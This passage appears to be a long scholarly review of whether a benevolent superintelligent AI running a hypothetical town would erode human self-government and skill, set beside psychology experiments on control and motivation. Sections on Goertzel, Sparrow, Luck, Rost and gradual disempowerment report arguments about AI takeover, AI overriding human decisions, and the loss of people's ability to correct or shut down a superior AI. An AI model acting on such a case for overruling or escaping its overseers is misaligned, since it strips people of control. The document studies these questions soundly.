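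Forster's characters have lost the skill to repair what they depend on. Williamson's hero could still do plenty, but the robots won't let him, so he sits with his hands folded. Ostrey's AI forbids very little, which makes the town more like the Culture, the civilisation in a series of novels Iain M. Banks began in 1987. Vast artificial intelligences called Minds run the Culture's ships and cities. Its human citizens don't need money and live in good health for about four hundred years. Banks writes that the Culture can't satisfy one desire from within itself, "the urge not to feel useless". Its citizens satisfy it by interfering, with good intentions, in less advanced civilisations.

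### Yudkowsky's objection and Goertzel's nanny

The Culture became a standard example in arguments about AI. In *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, complains that its citizens face little real challenge. Their games are complicated but have no lasting consequences, and when they ask a Mind for something, the Mind provides it instead of telling them to work out how to get it themselves.

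Yudkowsky's main complaint is that the Minds have replaced people as the main characters. He compares them to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia books, who could have beaten the White Witch without the four children who supposedly help him. He asks readers whether they would prefer the same health, wealth and freedom with no Minds above them. To a reader who objects that the wealth depends on the Minds, he replies that the reader has admitted the Minds are a drawback people accept for the sake of the wealth. Doing good works doesn't make people the main characters again either, because a Mind could do them better and faster.

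This objection is about people's role in events, so it would hold even if every citizen of the Culture stayed sharp and energetic. But it depends on a preference that not everyone shares. One commenter on the essay argues that ambitious people have wrecked most human civilisations and that the Culture's humans need the Minds for protection. That may be right, but a need for protection justifies a police force and doesn't settle who should run everything else.

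Yudkowsky proposes letting people grow more intelligent at a comfortable pace and making the first superintelligence without consciousness, so that people don't create a greater being that overshadows them. The AI's lack of consciousness makes little difference to self-government, because the residents of Ostrey have lost the choice between the ring road and the swimming pool whether or not their AI has experiences.

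In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a temporary AI guardian. It would be about as far above humans as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge force of robots. It would work to end disease and scarcity, block dangerous technologies, and avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance.

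Goertzel argued that nobody can halt technological progress, that progress lets ever smaller groups do ever more damage, and that human institutions can't keep watch well enough to prevent that damage. He also thought an AI nanny would be much easier to build than a vastly superhuman AI that reliably stayed friendly. He considered a permanent ban on new technology undesirable, so he wanted the nanny only to delay its development. He called the idea of an AI nanny odious, but no more so than government, which he also thought necessary.

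Goertzel's AI nanny would have to hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, or about eight generations. He suggested that people might launch the nanny again if they had not solved the hard problems by then. Mill's educating despot trains his subjects to replace him, but none of the goals Goertzel lists requires the nanny to give anyone practice at governing. The majority clause would give people more say than they have in Ostrey, but only as a check on what the AI has already decided to do. Goertzel also considered what would happen if somebody noticed a fatal flaw after the nanny had started work, and his whole answer was "Oops."

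### Why a friendly AI would still be a master

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1970 that if people were lucky, the computers might decide to keep them as pets. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that even this lucky outcome would be a disaster. He relies on Pettit's definition of domination, under which one agent dominates another to the extent that it can arbitrarily interfere in certain choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the interfering agent to follow the interests of the people affected, as those people judge them.

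Sparrow's argument has these steps:

1. People are free only if nobody dominates them.
2. An agent dominates people if it has the capacity for arbitrary interference, even if it never uses it.
3. Power over people is arbitrary unless they can effectively contest it and, as a last resort, overthrow whoever holds it.
4. A superintelligent AI could interfere in people's choices and defeat their attempts to limit its power.
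5. Friendliness changes what such an AI wants to do, but not what it is able to do.
6. So people who live under a friendly superintelligence are unfree.
7. Freedom is important enough to give people a strong reason not to build one.

Ostrey fails the third step on its first day, because its residents can't overrule the AI.

Sparrow considers three ways people might stay free under a benevolent AI. The AI might ask people what they want and only carry that out, but they couldn't stop it if it ceased to listen. It might come with a guarantee that it will never want to harm them, but it could still harm them if it did want to. Or its design might make it incapable of wanting to harm them, which Sparrow accepts would preserve their freedom. He doubts that anyone could build such an AI, and warns that making its motives permanent would also make permanent any mistake its designers had made about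 human interests. The difference between an AI that never will want something and one that never can is very fine, and Sparrow admits that an AI guaranteed to be friendly pushes republican intuitions about freedom to their limits.

*Digital Domination* (2025), which applies the same theory to AI, gives the example of a slave who expects his master to intervene and adjusts his behaviour to suit him. The master then controls him without having to intervene. Sparrow likewise expects people to pander to a superintelligence, as pets do to their owners. Pandering would be pointless in Ostrey, where flattery doesn't affect the AI's decisions, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

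The philosopher Morgan Luck replied to Sparrow in the same journal, *AI & Society*. In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people but denies that this has to be bad. Luck first replaces the AI in Sparrow's argument with God, who could also interfere in anyone's choices and couldn't be removed from power. Luck argues that anyone who agrees with Sparrow should therefore hope that God doesn't exist, so people who hope that God exists must reject one of Sparrow's premises.

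Luck suggests rejecting the premise that people should want complete freedom, and supports this with two imagined futures. In both, humanity becomes decadent and decides to destroy alien civilisations to protect its luxury. In the first, the AI cannot act against human interests, so the attack goes ahead. In the second, it can, and it prevents the attack. Luck argues that the second future is plainly better, so people should want "optimal freedom", the most freedom they can have while something can still stop them for the right reasons. Luck also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents can't care for children properly without some power to dominate them, but Luck grants that adults are not vulnerable in the way children are.

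The comparison with God doesn't count against a republican who is happy to hope that God doesn't exist. The war example is stronger, but it concerns people who are about to harm others, and most defenders of liberty already think someone may stop a massacre. It doesn't show that an AI may make a town's decisions about its swimming pool. Luck even says that it would be wrong to stop a parent from scolding a child slightly too harshly, because doing so would restrict the parent's freedom too much. An AI that followed this principle would leave decisions about the pool, the drains and most of the budget to the residents.

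So Sparrow and Luck both have reasons to object to Ostrey, but they would disagree about a town where the AI had overwhelming power and used it only to prevent atrocities. Sparrow would call its people unfree and count this as a grave loss. Luck would agree that they were less free but think the loss worth accepting. They differ over how much non-domination is worth, though Sparrow grants that people should perhaps agree to become an AI's pets in some circumstances.

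Like Pettit's own objection, Sparrow's argument doesn't depend on the erosion claim, since none of its steps is about people's abilities. But erosion could make a free town unfree. Suppose the residents kept a legal right to dismiss the AI and a working switch, but nobody could run the water supply afterwards. They would still have the legal power to contest its decisions, but that power would no longer be effective, as the third step requires it to be.

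### Dahl's guardians and an AI that knows more

Guardianship is rule by those held to know best. Its defenders since Plato have compared government to navigation or medicine, where passengers and patients don't vote on what to do. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), Robert Dahl answered that guardians would need to know what is good for people, be disposed to pursue it, and have the technical knowledge to achieve it. He thought no group of humans had all three. Most political decisions involve trade-offs between values, which no science covers, and expertise in one field doesn't carry over to others. Power also tends to corrupt those who hold it. Dahl added that only self-government offers hope that people in general, not just a few, will learn to act as morally responsible adults.

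Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, observes that a superintelligent AI might meet the knowledge requirements that Dahl thought no human could. If it did, opponents of guardianship would lose their easiest objection and have to rely on others. One is that guardianship commits what the philosopher David Estlund calls the expert/boss fallacy, the mistake of thinking that people's superior knowledge gives them a right to rule.

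Dahl's point about trade-offs also holds, at least in part. Ostrey's AI can predict how many minutes a ring road would save each driver and how many children would learn to swim in a new pool. But if residents disagree about how much the minutes matter compared with the swimming, there may be no fact the AI could discover that would settle the disagreement.

Rost argues that theories of government assume "cognitive comparability", a rough similarity of mind between rulers and ruled. To test what happens without that similarity, he imagines an AI authority much more modest than Ostrey's. It has a limited task, such as checking that countries obey a treaty, and is at least trying to do its job. Human institutions can override it and must periodically renew its mandate. Rost finds that even this arrangement fails structurally on four of six requirements.

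Rost thinks better institutions might stop the AI's remit from growing and remove the danger of relying on a single system. He thinks technical progress may help with accountability and with the ability to correct or shut down the AI. In his view, legitimacy and non-domination call for new theory. Legitimacy is a problem because citizens can't endorse reasons they are unable to follow, and non-domination is a problem because nobody knows what effective control would mean over an agent that outperforms its controllers at everything.

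He explains the pattern by comparing the AI with a central bank. The bank's reasoning may be obscure, but legislators can question its governor, check whether it has met its inflation target, and appoint a new governor. These checks work separately, so a weakness in one needn't undermine the others. With a radically superior AI, every check depends on the overseers' ability to judge what it is doing, so they all weaken together.

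People might judge the AI by its record instead, as patients judge a surgeon whose technique they don't understand. The philosopher Joseph Raz's theory of authority allows this, but Rost objects that the AI could influence the measures people use to judge it, and might be the only one able to tell whether those measures still captured what people cared about. This objection has less force for simple services, because a resident of Ostrey can tell whether the house is warm much more easily than whether the school has taught the children to think.

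A critic could say that an AI was bound to fail a test drawn from democratic theory. Rost replies that the same test gives mixed results for existing institutions such as central banks and the European Commission. This only partly answers the objection, because humans run all of those institutions, so the disputed assumption about similar minds holds for each of them.

Rost also describes how a limited authority might grow into something like Ostrey's. Legislators see the AI do one job well, so they lawfully give it another, and after enough sensible votes there is little left for them to do. The framework gives reasons to think that people could not check a superior AI even at their best, but it does not cover effects on human agency, such as whether living under the AI would make people worse at checking anyone.

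### Enfeeblement and the loss of care

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell warns that relying on machines could enfeeble people. He points out that civilisation has always had to pass its knowledge from one generation of human minds to the next. Once machines can hold that knowledge and act on it, people have much less reason to spend years learning it. He compares people in that position to "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines". He thinks no technical fix can make people want to learn, so the remedy has to be a cultural renewal of respect for autonomy, agency and ability.

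The philosopher B. Scot Rousse worries more about the loss of care than about the loss of know-how. His paper *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* divides care into skills. *Receptivity* is being open to concerns that nobody planned, as when a person falls in love. *Articulation* is turning a vague unease into words that others can act on. His example is the phrase "sexual harassment", which helped women recognise a common mistreatment and organise against it. *Commitment under uncertainty* is committing oneself to a project that may fail. *Coordination* is making requests and promises, repairing the arrangement when something goes wrong, and holding one another to account.

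Care in this sense is morally neutral, and Rousse notes that drug cartels care about their operations too. He predicts that fewer things will matter to people, not that they will become selfish. He argues that people keep these skills by using them, so an AI that resolves every uncertainty and chooses the best option leaves them nothing to practise on. This is another version of the erosion claim, but Rousse focuses on drive rather than skill, which is Russell's focus.

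The argument is philosophical and isn't backed by measurements. It also applies unevenly to Ostrey. The AI can guarantee dinner and a working boiler, but it can't guarantee that a marriage will last or that anybody will like a resident's novel, so people would still have plenty of chances to commit themselves to something uncertain. Coordination looks more vulnerable. Councils and volunteer fire crews depend heavily on the habit of keeping promises about shared work, and neighbours seldom need such promises from one another when the AI handles all the town's common business.

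Rousse doesn't think helpful AI must have this effect. It could help people put a concern into their own words without drafting the complaint for them. Whether a benevolent AI enfeebles people would then depend on how it helps, and Ostrey's way, finishing the job before anyone notices it, is close to the worst case.

### When institutions no longer depend on people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes another way people could lose control, even if no one becomes weaker or lazier. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests as well as they do partly because people control them deliberately, such as by voting and choosing what to buy. A reason that is easier to overlook is that these systems have all relied on human work and cooperation. If AI replaces people in enough roles, people lose the influence that came from being needed,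 and their deliberate control becomes much harder to defend.

A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to educate them and keep them productive. It also needs soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials, who may refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on oil or similar income. These states can manage without taxing their people, their citizens take less part in politics, and their rulers can buy the loyalty of the groups they still need. Income from AI could put any state in this position. In the milder version of Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, crime falls, services improve, and people still vote, but neither voters nor politicians have much influence over what happens.

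The mechanism equally affects people who have kept all their skills. Soldiers brave enough to refuse an order lose their influence once the army no longer needs them, even if they are as brave as before. Evening classes in public finance could restore lost skills, but they would not give anyone bargaining power.

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) distinguishes three possible outcomes. Domination is being subject to illegitimate power, disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the direction of civilisation, and incapacitation is the loss of people's capacity to build flourishing lives. By Sparrow's argument, Ostrey's residents are dominated, and within the town they are disenfranchised by design. Whether they are also incapacitated is an open question that depends largely on whether the erosion claim is true.

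Kulveit and colleagues mainly fear that institutions which don't need people will stop looking after them. This can't happen in Ostrey because its AI is assumed to be good, and the hall stays warm even though nobody contributes anything. But their account does explain why the residents would be in a weak position if they wanted to run the town themselves again. They have no taxes or labor to withhold, and the AI pays their incomes.

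The loss of influence and the loss of skill can also reinforce each other. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and individuals stop developing skills that they expect machines to take over. A teenager who knows that the AI will do the town's accounts from next year has little reason to learn bookkeeping now. Choosing not to learn it is sensible and doesn't show a loss of motivation, but the town still ends up without a bookkeeper. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) connects the two losses in a loop like the one in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, which starts when human deliberation looks slow and ends when people can no longer contest the AI's decisions. This loop depends on the erosion claim. If that claim is false, the loop breaks, though people might still lack the power to make their objections count.

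Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises scenarios like that of Kulveit and colleagues for including only the feedback that makes things worse. In these scenarios, societies slide towards disaster without serious opposition, although people have often interpreted new technologies in conflicting ways, formed movements and changed the course of those technologies. This is a good reason not to treat gradual disempowerment as inevitable. The criticism applies best to the transition, when people still have jobs, votes and grievances. People in Ostrey have few grievances, and any movement there would need civic habits that may not survive.

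### Whether a good ruler makes democracy pointless

Defenders of rule by a benevolent AI can argue that democratic safeguards would lose much of their purpose if a ruler were reliably good and extremely competent. People vote because rulers may be selfish or incompetent, and they bind officials with fixed rules because officials may abuse their discretion.

This argument came up in a 2026 forum debate about a post called *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*. The post warns that whoever controls an artificial superintelligence (ASI) could defeat all opposition, so democracy would survive only if that person or system chose to allow it. It considers building an AI to protect democracy, but such an AI would have to resist attempts to change its purpose, so its designers couldn't correct a mistake. The post also concedes that the real goal is good government rather than democracy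 itself, and that locking in democracy might prevent people from finding something better.

One commenter goes much further, arguing that a benevolent superintelligence would make the rule of law and many rights unnecessary. On this view, the rule of law exists mostly because people can't fully trust governments. Every fixed rule gives a bad result in some case where everyone would prefer an exception, and a superintelligence could make all the right exceptions. Rules also let people know in advance what they may do, but a superintelligence could answer each person's question. The commenter also argues that Americans protect hate speech largely because they fear a government that began banning things would go too far, which a perfect judge would not do.

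The commenter is right that much of a constitution is protection against bad rulers. But asking the AI what is allowed is a poor substitute for having a rule. A resident who knows the building code can plan an extension without consulting anybody. Without a code, the resident would have to ask the AI about each wall and would depend on it for every plan. Pettit and Sparrow would also object that the resident still needs a master's permission, even if the master is kind and answers promptly.

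Another difficulty is that somebody has to establish that the ruler is "reliably good" and then notice if it changes. Rost calls the appeal to results the strongest case for AI government, but shows that it leads to a regress. People need independent measures to judge the results, and checking whether those measures are sound may require abilities that only the AI has. The Ostrey scenario avoids this problem by assuming that the AI is good. Real people deciding whether to give up elections couldn't assume that, and they would be giving up one of their few tools for correcting a mistake.

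In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that the standard reasons for markets and democracy will mostly still hold after very advanced AI arrives. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, they say that much of the knowledge an economy depends on is knowledge that people can't put into words and reveal only by choosing between real options at real prices. Some of it may not exist until they choose. A planner with unlimited computing power could process this information but would still need people to make the choices that produce it. The same could be true of the road and the pool, since residents may not know what they think until they have to make the decision and pay for it.

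Goldstein and Salib list five arguments for democracy: it leads to better-informed decisions, supplies public goods, allows credible promises that make revolution less likely, corrects errors, and helps people with different values compromise. A perfectly good and competent ruler would weaken several of these arguments. Ostrey's AI needs no electoral incentive to mend the water mains, and it makes few errors for voters to correct. The argument about compromise is weakened less, because benevolence doesn't settle whose idea of a good town should prevail.

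The commenter's list of precautions omits the educational benefit that Mill and Tocqueville claimed for self-government. This benefit is also an instrumental reason for democracy, but it doesn't depend on the ruler being bad, and it could become a stronger reason as the ruler improves and leaves people less to do. Anyone arguing that a good AI makes democracy pointless would have to show that people keep their abilities without democracy, or that losing them does little harm. They can reply that a truly good AI would take such a loss into account, and would return the council to the residents if the loss was serious enough. But then the AI's decision about whether to govern Ostrey would depend on whether the erosion claim is true.

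## Psychological experiments on control, choice and motivation

*Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock* (Seligman and Maier, 1967) provides the best-known evidence that animals give up when nothing they do makes a difference. The researchers strapped each of eight dogs into a hammock and gave it 64 electric shocks, which it could cut short by pressing a panel with its head. Eight more dogs received shocks of the same average length, but their panels did nothing. A third group of eight received no shocks. The next day, the researchers put every dog in a box divided by a shoulder-high barrier and gave it ten chances to escape a shock by jumping over.

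Six of the eight dogs with useless panels failed at least nine times out of ten. Only one of the unshocked dogs did as badly, and none of the dogs with working panels did. Since the dogs with useless panels had received the same amount of shock as those with working panels, the difference between these two groups must have come from whether they could control the shock.

Seligman and Maier concluded that the failing dogs had learned in the hammock that their actions had no effect, and still expected this in a new setting where it was false. They called this learned helplessness. A few of these dogs jumped the barrier once or twice, which stopped the shock, but then went back to enduring it. So they tried less and also learned less from success. If people are like this, the residents of Ostrey might waste a real chance to run something, even after an early success.

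Hiroto and Seligman (1975) found a similar effect in people. Some participants heard an unpleasant noise they couldn't stop, and others worked on unsolvable problems. Both experiences made people worse at escaping a later noise and at solving anagrams. The effect carried over from one kind of task to another, which would also have to happen for losing control of home heating to make someone worse at serving on a local council.

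In dogs, the effect of a single session wore off within two or three days. But in *Nontransient learned helplessness*, Seligman and Groves (1970) found that dogs still failed to escape a week after repeated sessions, and that beagles raised in cages were more susceptible than mongrels of unknown history. The mongrels may have had more practice at fending for themselves, or the breeds may just differ. In *Alleviation of Learned Helplessness in the Dog*, Seligman, Maier and Geer (1968) cured helpless dogs by repeatedly pulling them through the escape movement until they began to make it themselves.

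### The reversal of the theory

In *Learned Helplessness at Fifty* (2016), Maier and Seligman wrote that their original explanation was backwards. Prolonged stress produces passivity by default, so the dogs had not learned to be passive. An animal can instead learn that it has control, and this learning prevents the passivity.

Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023), in *From helplessness to controllability*, describe the evidence, which comes mostly from rats that could stop shocks to the tail by turning a wheel. Prolonged shock excites brainstem cells that release serotonin, which causes later passivity and fear. If the rat's own action ends the shock, part of the prefrontal cortex detects this and quiets those cells. When researchers switched off this region, rats learned to turn the wheel as well as ever but ended up as passive as rats with no control. Switching it on during inescapable shocks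 made rats behave afterwards as if they had been in control.

The protection also lasted much longer than the helplessness. Adolescent rats that learned to stop shocks at 35 days old still resisted the effects of inescapable shock 56 days later, as adults.

The revised theory changes which residents of Ostrey a supporter of the erosion claim should worry about. On the original theory, anyone who lost control was in danger, because they would learn from each day under the AI that effort is useless. On the revised theory, the adults who once ran the council and repaired their own boilers should still be partly protected by that experience. Their grandchildren, who never had it, would have nothing to unlearn but would still have to discover that their actions could change things, much as Kant's toddler has to discover that it can walk.

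Baratta and colleagues found that female rats learned to turn the wheel as well as males did but gained no protection from it. The females had learned the movement as a habit, using a brain circuit that doesn't track whether an action causes its result. When researchers pushed them towards using the circuit that does, the protection appeared. Baratta and colleagues say the parallels in humans are unknown, so it would be rash to draw conclusions about women. But the finding suggests that exercising control out of habit may not be enough, and a town where people voted out of habit might benefit little from the voting.

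The larger difficulty for the erosion claim is that all these animals suffered harm they couldn't control, while Ostrey's residents enjoy comfort they can't control. The original theory treated the two alike, because what mattered was the missing link between action and result. Baratta and colleagues recall that at first they expected "inescapable food" to interfere with learning too. On the revised theory, the process begins with prolonged stress, and a town with warm houses and good clinics has very little of that. *Trauma-Informed Design of Supported Housing*, a review of research for designers, goes further, taking the revision to mean that people by default expect to have no control over their surroundings. The shock experiments can't support that much, because they only show what animals do by default after a long ordeal. So if the revised theory is right, the best-known experiment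 in the field provides rather little evidence about benevolent rule.

### Animals with free food

A few experiments do test the effects of rewards that animals can't control. In 1972 Lynn Engberg and colleagues taught some pigeons to press a treadle for grain, gave others the same grain regardless of what they did, and then placed both groups in a cage where a lit key signalled food. The pigeons that had received free grain were slower to start pecking the key, and the researchers asked in their title whether this was "learned laziness". Critics pointed out that in this test food follows the light whether or not the bird pecks, so a bird that doesn't peck may have understood that it didn't need to.

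In 1986, Susan Mineka, Megan Gunnar and Maribeth Champoux ran an experiment that more closely resembles Ostrey. They raised some infant rhesus monkeys in cages where the monkeys could get food, water and treats by their own actions. Whenever these monkeys earned something, infants in another group received it too, regardless of what they did themselves. The monkeys with control later explored an unfamiliar playroom more readily and got used to a frightening mechanical toy sooner. The groups were small, and all the infants grew up with other young monkeys instead of their mothers, which is hard on them. Even so, the result suggests that getting things by one's own efforts early in life builds confidence that merely receiving them does not. It favours the erosion claim as it applies to children.

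A good deal of evidence also suggests that animals don't need hunger to make them work. In 1963 the psychologist Glen Jensen gave 200 rats a choice between a full dish of food and a bar that delivered the same food when pressed. Nearly all of them pressed the bar for some of their meals. Researchers have since seen this behaviour, called contrafreeloading, in many species, including pigeons, parrots, monkeys and bears. In a 1997 review, Ian Inglis, Björn Forkman and John Lazarus explained it as a way of gathering information, since an animal that keeps working at an uncertain source knows where else to find food if the easy source runs out. They found that animals do less of it when they are hungry or when the work is hard.

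On this evidence, Ostrey's free dinners shouldn't end effort, and being well fed might even encourage it. People would garden and fish, as many well-off people do now. But Jensen also found that rats pressed more if they had more practice pressing for food, so the taste for work partly depends on having worked. Domestic cats seem to lack this taste. In 2022, Mikel Delgado and colleagues offered 17 cats a food puzzle beside a tray of the same food, and the cats ate mostly from the tray. Karin Schütz and Per Jensen found that a modern egg-laying breed of chicken worked less for its food than the red junglefowl, the wild ancestor of the domestic hen. The hens' drive had declined over generations of being looked after, but breeders had also selected them for laying eggs, and Ostrey's residents are not being selectively bred.

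### Two floors of a nursing home

A nursing home is a better model of Ostrey than a shock box, because the staff mean well and do nearly everything for residents. In *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976), the psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin suggested that residents are often frail partly because they live in "a virtually decision-free environment", and that giving them decisions to make might reverse the damage.

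They tested this with 91 residents on two floors of a nursing home in Connecticut. The administrator called a meeting on each floor. On one, he told residents they were responsible for themselves and reminded them that they could decide how to arrange their furniture and spend their time. He let them choose a plant to look after and which night to see a film. On the other floor, he said the staff were responsible for making residents happy. These residents got a plant too, but the nurses watered it, and the staff assigned them a film night.

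Three weeks later, nurses judged that 93 per cent of the residents they rated on the first floor had improved overall, against 21 per cent on the second. The residents' own reports changed much less. According to the World Database of Happiness entry *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*, average happiness on a scale from 0 to 10 rose from 6.31 to 6.65 on the first floor and fell from 5.99 to 5.84 on the second. Only 45 residents gave these answers, about half of those on the two floors.

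The researchers chose at random which floor got which speech, but there were only two floors. A kinder nurse or livelier neighbours on one of them could have produced the whole difference, and no statistical analysis could rule that out.

Rodin and Langer went back 18 months later and reported that 7 of the 47 people on the floor with more responsibility had died, compared with 13 of the 44 on the other. They first gave this difference a z-score of 3.14, which would make it very unlikely to be chance. In 1978 the journal published a correction. Green (2014), a psychologist who looked it up, reports a corrected score of 1.74, with a p-value of about 0.08, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05. The Skeptic's *Hotels and houseplants* notes that other researchers have cited the original paper over 900 times and the correction perhaps three times. Harvard Magazine's *Mindfulness* (2010), a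 profile of Langer, repeated the claim about longer lives without mentioning the correction.

The Skeptic goes too far in concluding that there was no effect on mortality. The odds of death were 2.4 times as high on the second floor as on the first, which, if real, would mean an enormous benefit for the first floor. But there were so few deaths that the figures fit anything from a slight disadvantage for the first floor to nearly seven times the odds of death on the second, and that range doesn't account for the problem of having only two floors. The study can't settle whether responsibility prolongs life.

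Later versions of the experiment were also small. The World Database of Happiness entry *Study Banziger & Roush (1983)* describes a trial with 40 residents in Ohio. One group heard a speech about making their own decisions and received a bird feeder to look after, while another heard the administrator say that "your happiness is our responsibility". George Banziger and Sharon Roush reported that the residents with feeders became happier and more active, but they may have enjoyed watching the birds even without being responsible for the feeders. *Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence* describes a trial with 14 residents in each group. The experiments broadly agree, but with so few participants, their estimates of the size of the effects are not very reliable.

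### What happened when the visits stopped

Richard Schulz took more care to work out what was helping. In 1976 he arranged for students to visit residents of a retirement home in North Carolina over about two months, and divided 40 residents into four groups of ten. The first group chose when the student visited and for how long. The second group was told in advance of visits on the same timetable but had no say in them. The third group had the same number of visits without warning, and the fourth had no visits.

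Schulz found that residents who controlled the visits became healthier, more active and more hopeful than those with surprise visits or no visits. But residents who only knew when their visitor was coming did just as well. Anyone who controls an event can also predict it, and in this experiment predictability seems to have provided the whole benefit. This is encouraging for Ostrey, where the AI could publish its timetable years ahead. The result also casts some doubt on earlier studies of control, including the one with the plants, because they didn't separate control from predictability.

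Schulz and Barbara Hanusa checked on the same people 24, 30 and 42 months after the visits ended, and published the results in 1978. The two groups that had gained most had declined in health and zest for life, while the other two had stayed about the same. Schulz and Hanusa suggested that the residents in Connecticut had learned to think of themselves as capable, while those in North Carolina had gained control over one visitor and then lost it when the visitor left.

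Residents who had never controlled the visits declined too, so the damage may have come from losing a reliable friend. This weakens the result's common use as a warning against giving people control and then taking it away. For Ostrey, the more useful lesson is that it matters who supplies the responsibility. If the AI hands out choices as a programme of activities, any benefit could disappear when the programme ends, and the residents wouldn't have learned to make such choices for themselves.

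More recent work also suggests that the gains need constant upkeep. *Systematic review of the effective components of psychosocial interventions* looked at programmes that care-home staff ran for people with dementia, and found no evidence that any of them still worked after six months. A single speech by an administrator is a much weaker treatment than most of these programmes, which makes an effect on survival 18 months later more surprising.

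### What rewards do to interest

Self-determination theory, developed by the American psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, explains more generally what keeps people motivated. It holds that people have three psychological needs. *Competence* is the sense of being effective at things that stretch one's abilities, and *relatedness* is the sense of mattering to other people. *Autonomy*, as Deci and Ryan use the word, is the sense of doing something willingly. It doesn't require independence, so someone who gladly follows a doctor's advice is acting autonomously. When these needs are met, people show more intrinsic motivation, which means doing something for its own sake.

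By this theory, Ostrey isn't obviously bad for people. Residents who are happy to let the AI run the buses have lost no autonomy in Deci and Ryan's sense, and they still have one another. Competence is the need most at risk, because the AI does whatever is difficult and useful. Chess and choirs can still challenge people, but those who want to be good at something the town depends on have no opportunity to do so.

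The theory grew out of experiments on rewards. In 1971 Deci watched 24 students work on a puzzle over three sessions, and in the second he paid half of them a dollar for each problem they solved. In each session he left the room for eight minutes and measured how long they kept working on the puzzle by choice. The paid students spent about 50 seconds less of this time on the puzzle in the third session than in the first, while the others spent about 28 seconds more. The difference was suggestive but not statistically significant by the usual standard.

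Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett got a clearer result in 1973 with nursery-school children who liked drawing. They promised some of the children a certificate with a gold star for drawing. A week or two later, when the pens were out again but no award was offered, these children spent about 9 per cent of their time drawing, compared with 17 per cent for children who had received no award and 18 per cent for children who had received one as a surprise. The children who had drawn for a prize seem to have come to see drawing as something one does for prizes.

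Psychologists argued for years about how often rewards reduce intrinsic motivation. In 1994 Judy Cameron and David Pierce pooled 96 experiments and concluded that rewards do not generally reduce it, and that the exceptions were rare and easy to avoid. Deci, Ryan and Richard Koestner replied in 1999 with an analysis of 128 experiments. They found that expected, tangible rewards reduced the time people later chose to spend on an interesting task by about 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, depending on what people had to do for the reward. Praise increased that time. In 2001 Cameron and Pierce, with Katherine Banko, pooled 145 studies and found that rewards reduced intrinsic motivation when the task was interesting and the reward was only loosely tied to how well people did it. On dull tasks, rewards if anything raised interest.

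The two sides of the debate over rewards and motivation came to disagree more about emphasis than about the facts. Promising people a prize for doing something they already enjoy often weakens their interest in it. There is much less reason to expect this with chores, which make up most of a town council's work.

These findings also apply to Ostrey less directly than people often assume, because the AI doesn't pay residents for painting or attending meetings. It gives everyone a comfortable income whatever they do, and in the 1999 analysis, rewards given on those terms had no reliable effect on people's interest. The income itself therefore shouldn't make residents lose interest in their hobbies. Whether outside rules weaken norms that a whole community maintains is a separate question that needs evidence from communities.

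Choice has a more consistent effect. Erika Patall, Harris Cooper and Jorgianne Robinson pooled 41 studies in 2008 and found that giving people a choice about a task raised their intrinsic motivation by about 0.3 standard deviations. Trivial choices, such as which colour of pen to use, raised it at least as much as important ones. Perlmuter and Monty reviewed earlier experiments on control and reported that people and animals perform better even when their control is an illusion. Ostrey's AI might therefore keep its residents fairly cheerful and motivated by giving them choices that have no real effect, but they would get no practice at making decisions that matter.

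### The price people put on deciding

Many people would prefer not to be managed in this way, and economists have tried to measure how strong that preference is. It is hard to isolate, since people may hold on to a decision only because they expect to make it better than anyone else would. Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz solved this problem in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014).

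Participants worked in pairs, and one person in each pair had the right to choose between projects and decide how much costly effort to put in. More effort gave a better chance of success. That person could also hand the decision to the partner, and had to state the minimum effort they would accept from the partner in order to do so. At exactly that minimum, keeping the decision and handing it over should be equally attractive.

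Each option could also be described as a lottery with certain odds of winning certain sums. Later in the experiment, the researchers showed people the two lotteries without saying where they came from and asked what each was worth to them. Someone who cared only about money should have valued both the same. On average, people valued the lottery from handing over the decision about 17 per cent more than the one from keeping it. They had therefore required a better deal to give up the decision than money alone could justify.

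Other experiments had similar results. David Owens, Zachary Grossman and Ryan Fackler let people bet either on their own answer to a quiz question or on a partner's, and estimated that participants gave up 8 to 15 per cent of their expected earnings to rely on themselves. Sebastian Bobadilla-Suarez, Cass Sunstein and Tali Sharot found in 2017 that people made their own choices even when they would have earned more by delegating, and that overconfidence didn't explain this.

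So people value deciding for its own sake, at least to some extent. But 17 per cent is modest, and if an AI managed a household's money or health much better than its members could, the benefits would easily exceed that. The participants also gave up only a little money, for a decision that took a minute. Nobody knows how much they would pay to keep making such decisions every evening for thirty years, or whether people who had never made them would pay anything.

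### When people would rather not choose

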